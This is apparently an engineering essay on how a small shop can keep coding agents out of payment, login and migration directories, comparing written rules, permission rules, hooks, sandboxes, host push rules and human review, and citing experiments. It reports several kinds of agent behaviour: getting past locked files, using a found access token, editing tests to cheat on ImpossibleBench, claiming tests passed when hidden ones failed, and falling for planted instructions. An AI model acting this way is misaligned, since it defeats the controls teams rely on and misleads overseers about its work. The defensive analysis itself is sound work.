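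The remaining $400 depends on how migrations reach production. Wisp's release pipeline uses a standard Prisma command that applies every pending migration. If the shop had a similar job that started after every merge, a script that dropped `billing_address` would run with the job's credentials, even though the agent had none. Biba's rule against a low-integrity program calling a high-integrity one was meant to prevent this. Approval of the file would then be the last check before the data is deleted. If a lock leads an engineer to examine each migration and prevent four-fifths of the expected harm, it saves $320 a year.

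Replit's current system has a stronger check. Its agent can't modify the production database, but its changes to the development database's structure go to production when the user publishes. Replit first flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If the shop had such a step and it cut the $400 by four-fifths, $80 would remain. A lock that added a second, equally effective check would save $64 of that, but it would interrupt the agent on every migration, including the many that only add a column.

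The objection therefore holds for a team that carefully approves migrations just before running them, but not for one that runs merged migrations automatically. It also doesn't cover migrations that have already run. Both teams need to protect those, because editing one makes test databases differ from production. The shop could do this without locking the directory by adding a test that rejects changes to merged migrations but lets the agent add new ones. The release job could then run additive migrations automatically and hold destructive ones until an engineer approved them.

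## Rules given to the agent only as instructions

The fourth premise is that the rule constrains the agent. The easiest rule to write is a sentence in an instruction file, such as "Do not edit `auth/`." It takes a minute, requires no glob patterns, and applies to every coding agent that reads the file, but whether an agent follows it depends on the model.

### How the sentence reaches the model

Most harnesses read AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md when a session starts and add the text to what the model receives. In an experiment on such files, Khatri (2026, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*) added the text to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. Codex had no option for that, so Khatri put the text before the user's request. Either way, a rule in the file is more text for the model to take into account.

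If the shop has written the instruction but no path rule, the harness handles the model's request to edit `auth/session.py` like any other edit, because no permission rule covers the file.

An instruction also has to be in a file that the harness loads. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on tasks from 49 open-source repositories that have rules for AI contributors. Many of the rules were in places such as the contributing guidelines, which harnesses don't load automatically. The agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs, and in 242 of the 248 violations, the agent had not opened it.

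Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because a developer who adds a security rule gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it. Testing helps less with a written instruction than with a path rule, because a harness that blocks a trial edit to `auth/` should block it again tomorrow, while a model that declines the edit because of an instruction may make it in the next session.

### How often agents follow written instructions

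In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared instruction files with the code that agents committed in real projects. For each instruction that would leave visible evidence in the code, they used a language model to write a small checking script, which they then ran on the agents' commits. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54 percent every time, 37 percent never, and 8 percent some of the time. The average compliance rate was 60 percent.

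These figures are rough. The typical instruction had only three relevant commits, and when the researchers checked 94 of the scripts by hand, only 67 tested the right thing. Just 18 of the instructions were about security. The all-or-nothing pattern is more reliable. Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86 percent either always or never. The shop's sentence might therefore work nearly every time or hardly at all, even though the average is 60 percent.

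The wording of an instruction can make a large difference to whether agents follow it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four wordings of a requirement that the agent put a marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. The requirement was added to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks, and a session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. The table shows the percentage of compliant sessions.

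| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment…") | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify… without…") | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Rewording the direct instruction as a prohibition cut Sonnet 5's compliance from 72 to 17 percent. Adding a reason improved one model's compliance, reduced another's and made no real difference to Opus 5's. The two open models ran in a different harness, which may partly explain their low scores.

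The experiment used only one sentence for each style, and it tested whether agents would do something extra, not whether they would leave something alone. "Never edit `auth/`" is a simpler prohibition than the one in the table and may work better. Still, a team whose developers use several models can't assume the same sentence will work with all of them.

### A rules file compared with a gate

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written rules with an enforced barrier, and deposited the design, predictions and analysis code in a research archive before running the experiment. Four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked on small web applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. Claude Code completed all 20 applications under each condition, and the other agents completed about 12.

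Each application came with a three-step task and a set of tests hidden from the agent. The agents worked under three conditions: with no instruction file, with a 278-word file of rules about matters such as money arithmetic, passwords and retried requests, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. Dhuri turned off the vendors' permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone. The table shows the average percentage of hidden tests passed at the end of the task.

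| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5 | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Codex | 99.0 | 67.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1 | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| All four | 98.2 | 90.9 | 97.0 |

Dhuri compared each agent's scores on the same application with and without the rules file. The file lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points, or 1.3 points excluding Codex.

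Codex lost a third of its score because two rules conflicted. One was to require an idempotency key, a label that prevents a double charge, for any request that someone might retry. The other was to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex required a key on routes where the task hadn't mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so the application rejected their requests. Dhuri hadn't planned the conflict and accepts that Codex's reading was defensible, since the file also instructed agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The other three agents had the same instructions but implemented only what the task specified.

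In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although it failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, but they were based on its own interpretation of the rule. OWASP warned about this weakness in agent-written tests.

Dhuri also searched the finished code for the kinds of bugs that the rules were meant to prevent. Automatic checkers flagged 31 places, but all were false alarms. The code had no real bugs of those kinds under any condition, so the file of rules could not have reduced their number. This is some evidence that current agents write such code well, but the applications had only about 60 to 125 lines each, and a file of rules might be more useful on something harder.

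In the second part of the study, Dhuri tested three of the agents on four boundaries: a service route that refused them, a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in material they had to read, and an unnecessary outside package. The rules file now included a sentence about the boundary being tested. For the first three boundaries, Dhuri also put a gate between the agent and a simulated service. The gate was a filter that blocked a fixed list of requests without using a model.

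Agents attempted a forbidden request in five of the 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked them all.

These counts don't show whether the file changed anything. Dhuri meant to run the agents both with and without the gate, but a mistake in the script applied the gate to every no-file and rules-file run. Only the neutral-file runs had no gate, and in seven of those 45 runs a request of the forbidden kind reached the service. Each condition also had only 15 runs at each boundary, fewer than the 20 that Dhuri had required in advance for a verdict.

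One secondary result suggests the file had some influence. At the destructive boundary, OpenCode used an access token it found in the repository in all five runs without the file. When the file included a rule against using credentials it hadn't been given for the task, OpenCode tried once in five runs, and the gate blocked that attempt.

Dhuri lists other limits. The study ran each combination of agent, application and condition once, had one person do all the scoring, and tested a single rules file. The gate also guarded web requests, not file paths, so the results apply to `auth/` only by analogy.

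Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice. The Codex case is better evidence for this than the five blocked attempts, because the same text produced different behavior in different agents. "Do not edit `auth/`" is less open to interpretation than the rule about retries, but it still leaves unclear whether the agent may add a new file there or run a formatting tool that rewrites every file in the repository. A path rule on edits settles the first question, and a sandbox can settle the second.

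### When the task needs the protected file

A prohibition is easy to follow when the task doesn't require breaking it, but the agent can't finish the saved-card job without changing `payments/`.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested a conflict between a prohibition and a task. Agents received a summary of an earlier conversation, then a task that required editing a file in `auth/`. When the user had said not to touch `auth/`, 98 percent of the agents' plans avoided the file, compared with 6 percent when nobody had said so (48 plans in each case). A short, specific prohibition can evidently redirect almost every plan, even at the expense of the task. But the study recorded plans, not edits, and the prohibition came from the user in conversation, which agents may follow more closely than a line in a repository file.

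Yang and colleagues report much less encouraging results. Some of the repositories in their study ban AI contributions, and others reserve certain steps for a human. Without help, none of the four agents followed either kind of rule in any run. When the researchers copied the ban into the instruction file, three agents still never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused in three of 30 runs. When agents were told which rule they had violated and asked to correct it, the best one withdrew its contribution in seven of 30 runs. But the same kind of message raised compliance with rules about running tests to at least 90 percent for every agent.

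The two studies' results probably differ because the rules left the agent different amounts of work it could still do. An agent that obeys a ban on AI contributions has to abandon the whole job, while one that obeys "do not edit `auth/`" can still do the rest and describe the missing part. The directory rule is therefore likely to work better than the ban did, though the evidence for that is indirect. The rules that reserve steps for a human are closer to the shop's case, but each agent had only nine or ten valid runs with them. Even with no compliance in nine runs, the true compliance rate could still be as high as 34 percent.

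### Saying that the lock is deliberate

Instructions can also support a lock that already exists. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, gave three models tasks that required changing a locked file. With no explanation of the lock, each model got past it in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an explicit rule to the project's instructions that read-only files were off limits, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got past the lock, and Kimi K3 did in 13 runs.

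Another model simulated the user and the computer in these runs, and the study didn't test any Claude models. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6 percent, but the drop is still far too large to be chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also one of the models that never refused a banned contribution in the study by Yang and colleagues, which fits the idea that agents obey a limit on one file more readily than a ban on the whole job.

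When a file is locked without explanation, an agent may not know whether the lock is intentional. Files sometimes have the wrong permissions by accident, and a user who asks for a change may well want the agent to fix them. A written rule removes that ambiguity. The rule was already explicit in Kimi K3's 13 runs, so they need another explanation.

A team that locks a directory should therefore say that the lock is deliberate. It can do so in the instruction file and, if the harness allows custom messages, in the refusal itself. The shop might write:

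> Do not add, change or delete files in `payments/`, `auth/` or `db/migrations/`. These directories are read-only because mistakes in them can overcharge customers or destroy data. Call the existing payment functions instead of copying their logic elsewhere. If these directories need a change, describe it in your final message, and an engineer will apply it.

The first sentence is a direct instruction because that wording was the best or nearly the best for both Claude models in the experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues. The reason comes separately, so the instruction is complete without it. The third sentence addresses displacement, in which the agent puts pricing logic in unprotected files because of the lock, and no path rule can express a ban on that. The last sentence gives the agent an acceptable way to finish the job.

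### Effects on task success and cost

Instruction files don't seem to make agents much better at programming. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from repositories with developer-written files. Those files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Files that the agents generated themselves lowered it by 2 points, which could also be chance. Across the study, instruction files increased the cost of running the model by more than 20 percent on average, partly because the agents followed the instructions and so read more files and ran more tests.

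Khatri found no clear effect on success either. Claude Code succeeded in 53 percent of its attempts without the file and 56 percent with it, while Codex's success rate fell from 59 to 57 percent. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Khatri also examined the attempts that nearly succeeded and concluded that the agents had lacked programming skill rather than facts about the repository.

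Some specific facts did change how an agent worked. One repository's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about a quarter sooner. This was an exploratory result from five tasks, but it may help explain why studies disagree about how such files affect run time and token use. A file can reduce both by saving the agent wasted effort, or increase them if it requires more work. Voria and colleagues cite research by Lulla and colleagues in which projects with an AGENTS.md file had 29 percent shorter runs and 17 percent lower token use.

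A few sentences about protected directories should add very little to the cost of a task. In Dhuri's study, the whole 278-word file raised Claude Code's cost for a three-step task by 3 cents, from about 78 cents, and the task cost about the same with the neutral file. The larger risk is that a badly chosen rule leads an agent to do the wrong work, as happened with Codex.

### Which rules to leave as sentences

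Teams can give many security rules to the agent only as written instructions, unless they write their own checking code. Yan estimates that Claude Code's built-in controls fully match only about 4 percent of the security rules in CLAUDE.md files, or up to 16 percent under looser definitions of a match. The rest depend on things that a permission rule can't check. For example, one developer wants the agent to publish a package only when preparing a release, and another wants it never to log passwords or customers' locations.

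The shop also has rules that it gives the agent only as instructions. "Ask before changing how any amount is rounded, wherever the code is" would cover `lib/money.py`, which is outside the shop's listed directories. "You may correct spelling in comments" would prevent a common false alarm if no enforced lock blocked the edit. An instruction can state what the team wants and why, and leave the model to apply that to cases nobody listed.

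Despite this flexibility, a written instruction needs updating as much as a path rule does. If an engineer renames `payments/` to `billing/`, a person reading the old instruction would probably guess what it meant, but an agent might not. Dhuri cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file, against the evidence of the code, in about 90 percent of choices.

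Unlike most security rules, "Do not edit `auth/`" can be expressed almost exactly as a path rule. The argument for leaving it as an instruction is that enforcement is nearly redundant when models are obedient. In the earlier formula, *c* is the share of harmful edits that the rule stops. If the other three shares are each four-fifths, an instruction that stops 98 percent of harmful edits removes 50 percent of the total harm, while perfect enforcement removes 51 percent. An instruction that stops only 60 percent removes 31 percent.

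The shop can't tell in advance which of these it has. Suppose 200 tasks a year would lead an agent to edit `auth/`. At 98 percent compliance, four of those edits happen anyway, and at 60 percent, 80 do. The compliance rate can also change when a developer switches models or the vendor releases a new one, even if nobody edits the instruction file. An instruction offers limited protection against prompt injection, because the attacker's text reaches the model in the same way as the team's. Yan cites research in which malicious content overrode an application's instructions.

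A shop that has no customers yet could reasonably rely on the instruction and read the agent's changes before merging them. Once customers log in through `auth/`, a path rule is worth adding because it takes only a few lines to write and protects against the sessions in which the model doesn't comply. The instruction is still worth keeping alongside the rule, since Lim and Neo's results suggest that an unexplained restriction encourages agents to get around it.

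## Rules enforced by software

A path rule enforced by software works even if the model ignores it, but it stops only the writes that go through that software. If an agent tries to change `payments/`, the harness can refuse the tool call, the operating system can refuse the write, or the repository host, such as GitHub, can refuse the change when someone submits it. The share of harmful edits that a rule stops, *c* in the earlier formula, depends on which of these the shop uses.

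### Permission rules in the harness

Suppose the agent on the saved-card job tries to edit `payments/charge.py`, and the shop's deny rules are in place. In Claude Code, the request goes through four steps:

1. The model sends a tool call containing the file's path and the new text.
2. Claude Code runs any hooks that the team has set up for that kind of call. A hook is a script that can block the call.
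3. Claude Code checks its deny, ask and allow rules, and the deny rule for `payments/` matches.
4. Claude Code leaves the file alone and returns a refusal to the model, which can go on with the rest of the job.

Who can change a rule depends on where it is stored. The shop's rules are in a settings file in the repository, so anyone who can edit that file can change them. A developer can also add or remove rules during a session, and Anthropic says the change applies from the agent's next tool call. Administrators can instead distribute managed settings, and developers' settings and command-line options can't override the permission rules in them. Another option makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every other settings source.

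Claude Code also applies a repository's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies its allow rules only after the developer has agreed to trust the folder. When a new engineer clones the shop's repository, the three restrictions therefore apply from the start.

According to Anthropic, an Edit deny rule covers Claude Code's built-in file tools and the file commands Claude Code recognizes in the shell, but not every program the agent starts. The harness checks the text of the request before a command runs, and that text doesn't always show which files a program will change.

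This gap probably matters little for `payments/` and `auth/`, where agents mostly use the file tools. It matters more for `db/migrations/`, because agents often run a migration tool that writes the script. The shop's deny rule may therefore not block the most common way of creating a migration.

Few teams seem to declare such limits in their agents' configuration files. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* found explicit permissions in 0.5 percent of public agent configuration files (31 of 6,145), compared with 33 percent of the workflow files for GitHub's automated jobs. The 0.5 percent figure is rough because agent configuration files have no standard format for permissions, and the search may have missed some.

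### Hooks that run before an edit

Anthropic gives an example hook that protects chosen files. Claude Code passes the details of each edit to a script, which compares the file's path with a list of patterns. If the path matches one, the script writes a reason and exits with code 2. Claude Code then cancels the edit and passes the reason to the model. The shop could use that reason to explain the lock.

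The example matches each pattern anywhere in the path, so it is less precise than a permission rule. The pattern `auth/` would also block `lib/oauth/client.py`, because "oauth/" ends in "auth/". A permission rule is better for simply locking a directory.

Hooks are more useful when the decision depends on something other than the path. For instance, this script lets the agent add a migration but not edit an existing one:

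```bash
#!/bin/bash
FILE=$(jq -r '.tool_input.file_path // empty')

if [[ "$FILE" == */db/migrations/* && -e "$FILE" ]]; then
  echo "This migration already exists. Write a new one instead." >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

The shop would have to remove its deny rule for `db/migrations/`, because a hook's approval can't override a deny rule, although a hook that blocks a call does override an allow rule. The script is also a little too strict, since it stops the agent from correcting a draft it has just written. A fuller version would check whether the file is already in the main code.

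A hook registered for the Edit and Write tools doesn't run when a shell command changes a file, so it covers less than a permission rule. If a hook crashes with an exit code other than 2, Claude Code normally reports an error and allows the edit, unless the team has set the hook to block on failure. Even with that setting, the script above would allow every edit on a machine without `jq`, the program that extracts the path, because it would find no path and exit normally. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the script should refuse the edit when it finds no path.

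Developers can turn their hooks off, but hooks in managed settings keep running unless an administrator turns them off too.

### A writing role with no shell

One way to close the gap left by path rules is to stop the agent from starting programs at all. The control-plane design from June 2026 does this for its "scribe" role, mentioned earlier as an example of an allowlist. The design gives every agent one of five roles:

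| Role | Purpose | Writing | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Exploring and reviewing code | No | No |
| Scribe | Scanning code, writing documentation | Only in declared paths | No |
| Operations | Git, automated tests, deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Yes | Yes |

No role has both a path limit and a shell. Before a scribe writes a file, the software converts the path to a standard form and refuses the write unless the path starts with one of the agent's declared paths. Path-limited agents probably have no shell because this check examines only their own write requests, and programs started from a shell could write files without making such a request.

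The software checks roles at installation, and in tests it rejected all 15 definitions that gave a scribe or read-only agent a tool its role doesn't allow. The tests show that the check catches the errors it was built to detect, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents in practice. Enforcement also depends on the harness, since Claude Code rejects tools outside a role's list, while several other harnesses accept the role definition but do little or nothing to enforce it.

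A scribe can't run tests, so it would be a poor choice for the saved-card job. It would suit an agent that only keeps the explanations in `payments/docs/` up to date. The shop could declare that one folder and avoid the earlier problem of making an exception to a deny rule.

### Limits set by the operating system

An agent that needs a shell can still have a firm path limit if the operating system enforces it. Every program, whatever its language, has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, before it can change a file. A sandbox uses this:

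1. The harness starts the agent's command inside a sandbox that specifies which directories are writable.
2. The command, or another program that it starts, asks the kernel to open `payments/charge.py` for writing.
3. The kernel finds that the path is read-only and returns an error.
4. The program reports the error, and the harness passes its output to the model.

According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox boundary applies to each shell command and all its child processes, even if the command does more than its name suggests.

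The shop needs most of its workspace to be writable and three folders inside it to be read-only. On Linux, Codex does this by building the command's view of the disk in layers. It makes the whole disk read-only, then makes the workspace writable, and then makes the protected subfolders read-only again. The last layer takes precedence, so a command can write to `web/` but only read `payments/`. Codex protects some folders this way by default, and the shop's permission profile adds its three directories.

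On macOS, Codex runs each command under a profile for Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandbox. On Windows, the strongest version of its sandbox can run commands under a separate user account with fewer privileges.

When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the Edit deny rules to the sandbox's limits, so the shop doesn't have to write a second list. The rule for `db/migrations/` then also covers files that a migration tool tries to create. Anthropic's documentation lists deny rules among those that carry over, but not ask rules, so the sandbox may not enforce "ask".

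The two products differ when they can't enforce the limits. Codex refuses to go ahead, according to OpenAI. Claude Code's default is to show a warning and run commands without a sandbox. These settings change that:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The second setting prevents Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable. The third stops the agent from asking the user to approve running a command outside the sandbox after it has failed inside. An administrator can lock all three through managed settings. Developers can still add to the list of programs that run outside the sandbox, because Claude Code combines the entries from every settings file and has no option to accept only the managed ones.

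Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands, so the file tools still need permission rules. Anthropic warns that hooks and local MCP servers (separate programs that give the agent extra tools) run with the user's full access. To restrict all of these together, a team can run Claude Code entirely inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Anthropic says that in this runtime, a rule denying writes overrides one allowing them.

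Codex's sandbox is broader. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, it covers both the built-in file operations and the commands Codex starts. MCP servers and connections to other apps have separate controls, as do actions a user has approved to run outside the sandbox.

A sandbox can also limit which computers a command may contact, so it is the only one of the three layers that can directly restrict running a migration. Codex blocks network access by default, and Claude Code asks before a sandboxed command contacts a new domain. With such a limit, the agent's request to delete PocketOS's storage volume would have failed unless someone had allowed access to Railway. The protection weakens as the team allows more addresses, and an agent that can reach the production database for one purpose can reach it for another.

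### Formatters and code generators

The kernel can identify the process attempting a write and the target file, but not the purpose of the write. It can't distinguish an unwanted edit by the agent from a useful one by a formatter the agent started.

If the agent runs a formatter on the whole repository, the formatter tidies the files in `web/` but stops half done with an error in `payments/`, which is read-only. A migration generator fails for the same reason when it tries to create a script in `db/migrations/`. A test suite may fail if it writes temporary files beside the payment code.

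OpenAI says that Git, package managers and test runners inherit the sandbox's limits. When a developer's colleagues have changed files in `payments/`, Git has to rewrite those files to update the working copy, so an agent that runs Git inside the sandbox can't complete the update.

A permission rule causes fewer of these problems because it doesn't cover most programs. The sandbox covers more programs, so it blocks the unwanted writes that the rule misses, but it also blocks useful ones.

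The simplest solution is for an engineer to run the formatter or generator in a terminal outside the agent's sandbox. If engineers have to do this too often, the team can let a particular program run outside the sandbox whenever the agent starts it. The exemption covers everything the program does, so it is safest for a tool with one narrow job.

A hook is a more controlled alternative. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude Code runs the Prettier formatter on each file the agent edits. The team chooses the command, and the hook passes it only that file, so the formatter doesn't change the rest of the repository.

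The shop could use another hook to generate a migration whenever the agent changes `lib/models.py`. Hooks run outside the sandbox, so the generator could write to `db/migrations/`. But the migration would follow the agent's schema change, so if the agent removed `billing_address`, the generator would write a script to drop the column. The lock would only stop the agent from writing migrations by hand, so an engineer would still need to read the generated ones.

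OpenAI provides a command that runs any program under Codex's sandbox. Before giving an agent a task, the shop can run its formatter, generator and test suite this way to find out which need an exception.

### Rules on the repository host

Edits an agent makes on a developer's machine reach the repository host only when someone pushes them, which means uploading them to the shared repository. The host can enforce a path rule in two common ways.

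With a push rule, an administrator lists the restricted paths, and the host rejects any push that changes a matching file. With a required check, the host accepts the changes on a separate branch and runs a job on them, such as a script that fails if an agent's pull request changes files in `payments/`. The host won't merge the branch into the main code until the check passes.

Both methods examine the result, so they work regardless of which program wrote the file. They still work if a developer launched the agent from the wrong folder and the local rules never loaded, or if the sandbox didn't start. But they don't protect against anything that happens before the push, such as the five database losses described earlier.

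The code host identifies whoever pushes a change only by their account. If the agent pushes with an engineer's login, the same restrictions and exemptions apply to both of them. The shop should therefore give the agent its own account, without an exemption. GitHub Agentic Workflows avoids the problem because its `allowed-files` list applies only to the output of the agent's job.

An administrator sets a push rule in the host's settings, so nobody can change it by editing a file in the repository. But if a required check runs a script stored in the repository, the team has to protect that script as well.

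The main disadvantage of a push rule is the delay. A local permission rule blocks the agent's first attempt to edit `payments/charge.py`, so the agent can plan the rest of the job accordingly. A push rule might reject the same edit an hour later, after the agent has built a screen that depends on it. The whole push would fail, and somebody would have to separate the permitted changes from the rest. Push rules are therefore most useful as a backstop for local rules.

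### Read-only tests in ImpossibleBench

A lock prevents edits to a file, but the agent may still pursue the same goal in another way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this with test files. It took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. One version changed a single expected result, and the other added a requirement that conflicted with an existing one.

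The researchers instructed the agents to follow the description and not to modify the tests. A correct solution would fail the tests, so they counted every pass as cheating. They measured legitimate success separately, on the original tasks. The table shows the results for each level of access to the tests. The cheating rates come from the version with conflicting requirements.

| Access to the tests | Cheating | Success on the original tasks |
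|---|---|---|
| Full | GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49%; average of all models 38% | Average of 83% |
| Read-only | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1, but not eliminated | Restored after the drop caused by hiding the tests |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower than with full access |

Read-only access to the tests was the compromise that kept the agents useful. They could still learn what the code should do, but they gained nothing by changing the tests. The researchers enforced this by restoring the original tests before scoring. The shop could do the same with a required check that runs the main branch's copy of the tests on the agent's code.

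The methods models used to cheat suggest roughly how much cheating a read-only rule can prevent. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79 percent of the cheating by Claude models. If a rule had blocked those edits and Opus 4.1 had not cheated more often in other ways, its cheating rate would have fallen from 50 percent to 11 percent or less. GPT-5 used four methods, each in more than 14 percent of its cheating. Three of them left the tests untouched, so under the same assumption its rate would have stayed above 22 percent.

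These estimates assume that agents don't switch methods when one stops working, so the real reductions could be smaller. They still show that a lock's value depends on what the agent would otherwise do. Likewise, making `payments/` read-only prevents a bad edit to the charging function, but not a bad edit to discount code in another directory.

The results also support combining a lock with clear instructions. Every prompt in the study prohibited changes to the tests, in capital letters, and agents still made them. But on a set of simpler programming problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 to 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents on the SWE-bench tasks a way to end the task and ask for a human, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. A refusal message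 that tells the agent to describe the change for an engineer gives it a similar option.

A second model was a less reliable safeguard. When Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 reviewed records of the agents' work, they detected 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the simpler problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. Such a classifier can supplement a path rule, but the rule doesn't have to judge whether the agent's explanation is convincing.

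All of these models date from 2025, and current ones may cheat more or less often. Lim and Neo's 2026 experiment suggests that the underlying problem remains, since the models they tested usually got past an unexplained lock. Write restrictions should therefore use a lock that the agent's own account cannot change.

### Combining the layers

Suppose agents would make 100 harmful edits to the shop's protected files in a year, 80 with file tools or recognized commands and 20 through other programs. These figures are invented. A permission rule alone would stop 80, which makes *c* four-fifths. Adding a sandbox that stops the other 20 raises the share of harm removed in the earlier example from 41 to 51 percent.

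A push rule could also keep all 100 edits out of the shared code if the agent has its own account, but it would block them later and waste more work. The fourth premise is therefore sound for a team that combines a permission rule with a sandbox or a host rule. It is less sound for a team that relies on the permission rule alone, particularly for migrations.

The three deny rules and the sandbox settings are the best place for the shop to start, because they take only a few lines. A push rule is worth adding once several developers use agents on machines the shop doesn't manage centrally.

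| Layer | Edits with the agent's file tools | Files changed by programs the agent starts | Commands run on a live database | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission rule for a path | Refused | Refused for recognized shell commands only | Not covered | Anyone who can edit the settings, or only administrators if managed |
| Claude Code hook on Edit and Write | Refused if the script works | Not covered | Not covered | Anyone who can edit the settings, or only administrators if managed |
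| Scribe role | Refused outside declared paths | The agent has no shell | The agent has no shell | Whoever maintains the role definitions |
| Claude Code sandbox | Left to permission rules | Refused | Refused if the network limits exclude the database | Developers, or mainly administrators if managed |
| Codex sandbox | Refused | Refused | Refused if the network limits exclude the database | Developers, within limits set by administrators |
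| Push rule on the host | Rejected at the push | Rejected at the push | Not covered | Repository administrators |
| Required check on the host | Blocked before the merge | Blocked before the merge | Not covered | Administrators, and anyone who can change the script |

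## Changes the agent proposes and a human applies

The fifth premise is that the human who applies a change catches the agent's mistakes. In the earlier formula, *d* is the share of stopped mistakes that the human catches. If an engineer applies every proposed change to `payments/` without reading it, *d* is zero and the lock only delays the harm.

### Forms a proposal can take

When an agent proposes a change and a human applies it, the human may see one edit, a summary or the whole change, and the agent may or may not be able to test the change first.

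On the saved-card job, an "ask" rule prompts the engineer before each edit. This isn't strictly a case of the agent proposing a change and a human applying it, but it depends on the engineer's attention in the same way. The engineer sees one edit to `payments/charge.py` while the agent waits, and the agent may not yet have written the migration that the edit relies on.

A plan describes the whole job before the agent changes anything. If the plan includes storing full card numbers in the shop's database, an engineer who reads it can stop the job. But a plan contains no code, so the engineer can't tell from it whether the code will charge a customer twice.

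A patch file lists the exact lines to add and remove, and an engineer can apply it with one command. But if `payments/` is read-only, the agent can't run the tests with its patch in place, so the engineer receives untested code. A pull request avoids this if the agent works on its own branch, where it can edit and test everything, and the restriction applies only at the merge. Staged changes also avoid it, because the agent edits what look like ordinary files while other software keeps the edits separate from the real files until a human accepts them.

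| Form | What the human sees | Can the agent test the change first? | What puts it into effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt before each edit | One edit at a time | No | The harness, once the human agrees |
| Plan | A description of the whole job | No | The agent or an engineer, who then writes the code |
| Patch file | The exact lines | Only in a separate, writable copy | An engineer or a job |
| Pull request | The exact lines, often with test results | Yes, on its own branch | A merge on the repository host |
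| Staged changes | Every changed file, including those that programs changed | Yes | A command that only the human can give |

### Review by the code's owner

A pull request guarantees a human check only if the repository host requires one. On GitHub, the shop could name the owners of its three directories in the CODEOWNERS file:

```
/payments/       @shop/payments
/auth/           @shop/logins
/db/migrations/  @shop/database
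```

GitHub then asks the listed team to review any pull request that changes those files. The review is optional until an administrator requires a code owner's approval before merging. Another setting cancels an approval when new commits arrive, which matters if an agent keeps revising its work after approval. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner, since anyone who can change it freely can remove the owners of other files.

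Code-owner review applies to people's changes as well as agents'. It also relies on paths, so like the shop's denylist, it misses sensitive files that aren't listed. For example, nobody on the payments team has to see a change to `lib/money.py` unless the code-owners file lists it.

### GitHub's apply job

GitHub Agentic Workflows separates writing a change from applying it. In GitHub's *Under the hood*, the company explains that it designed the system on the assumption that an agent will try to write things it shouldn't. A run goes through these steps:

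1. The agent works in an isolated container. It can read the repository and its issues, but GitHub stores any request to write something there in a buffer.
2. After the agent exits, automatic checks filter the stored requests. They drop kinds of operation that the team hasn't allowed, enforce a limit on the number of pull requests, and remove secrets.
3. GitHub exports the agent's commits as a patch file.
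4. A separate job, which has write permission, compares the changed files with the team's allowlist and GitHub's list of protected files. By default it also refuses patches with more than 100 files or over one megabyte.
5. The job fetches the latest main code, applies the patch to a new branch and opens a draft pull request. Nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it as ready.

The agent can't change the draft setting. If a colleague has edited the same lines in the meantime, the job applies the patch to the older version of the code and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. According to GitHub, these pull requests don't trigger the automated tests unless the team sets that up.

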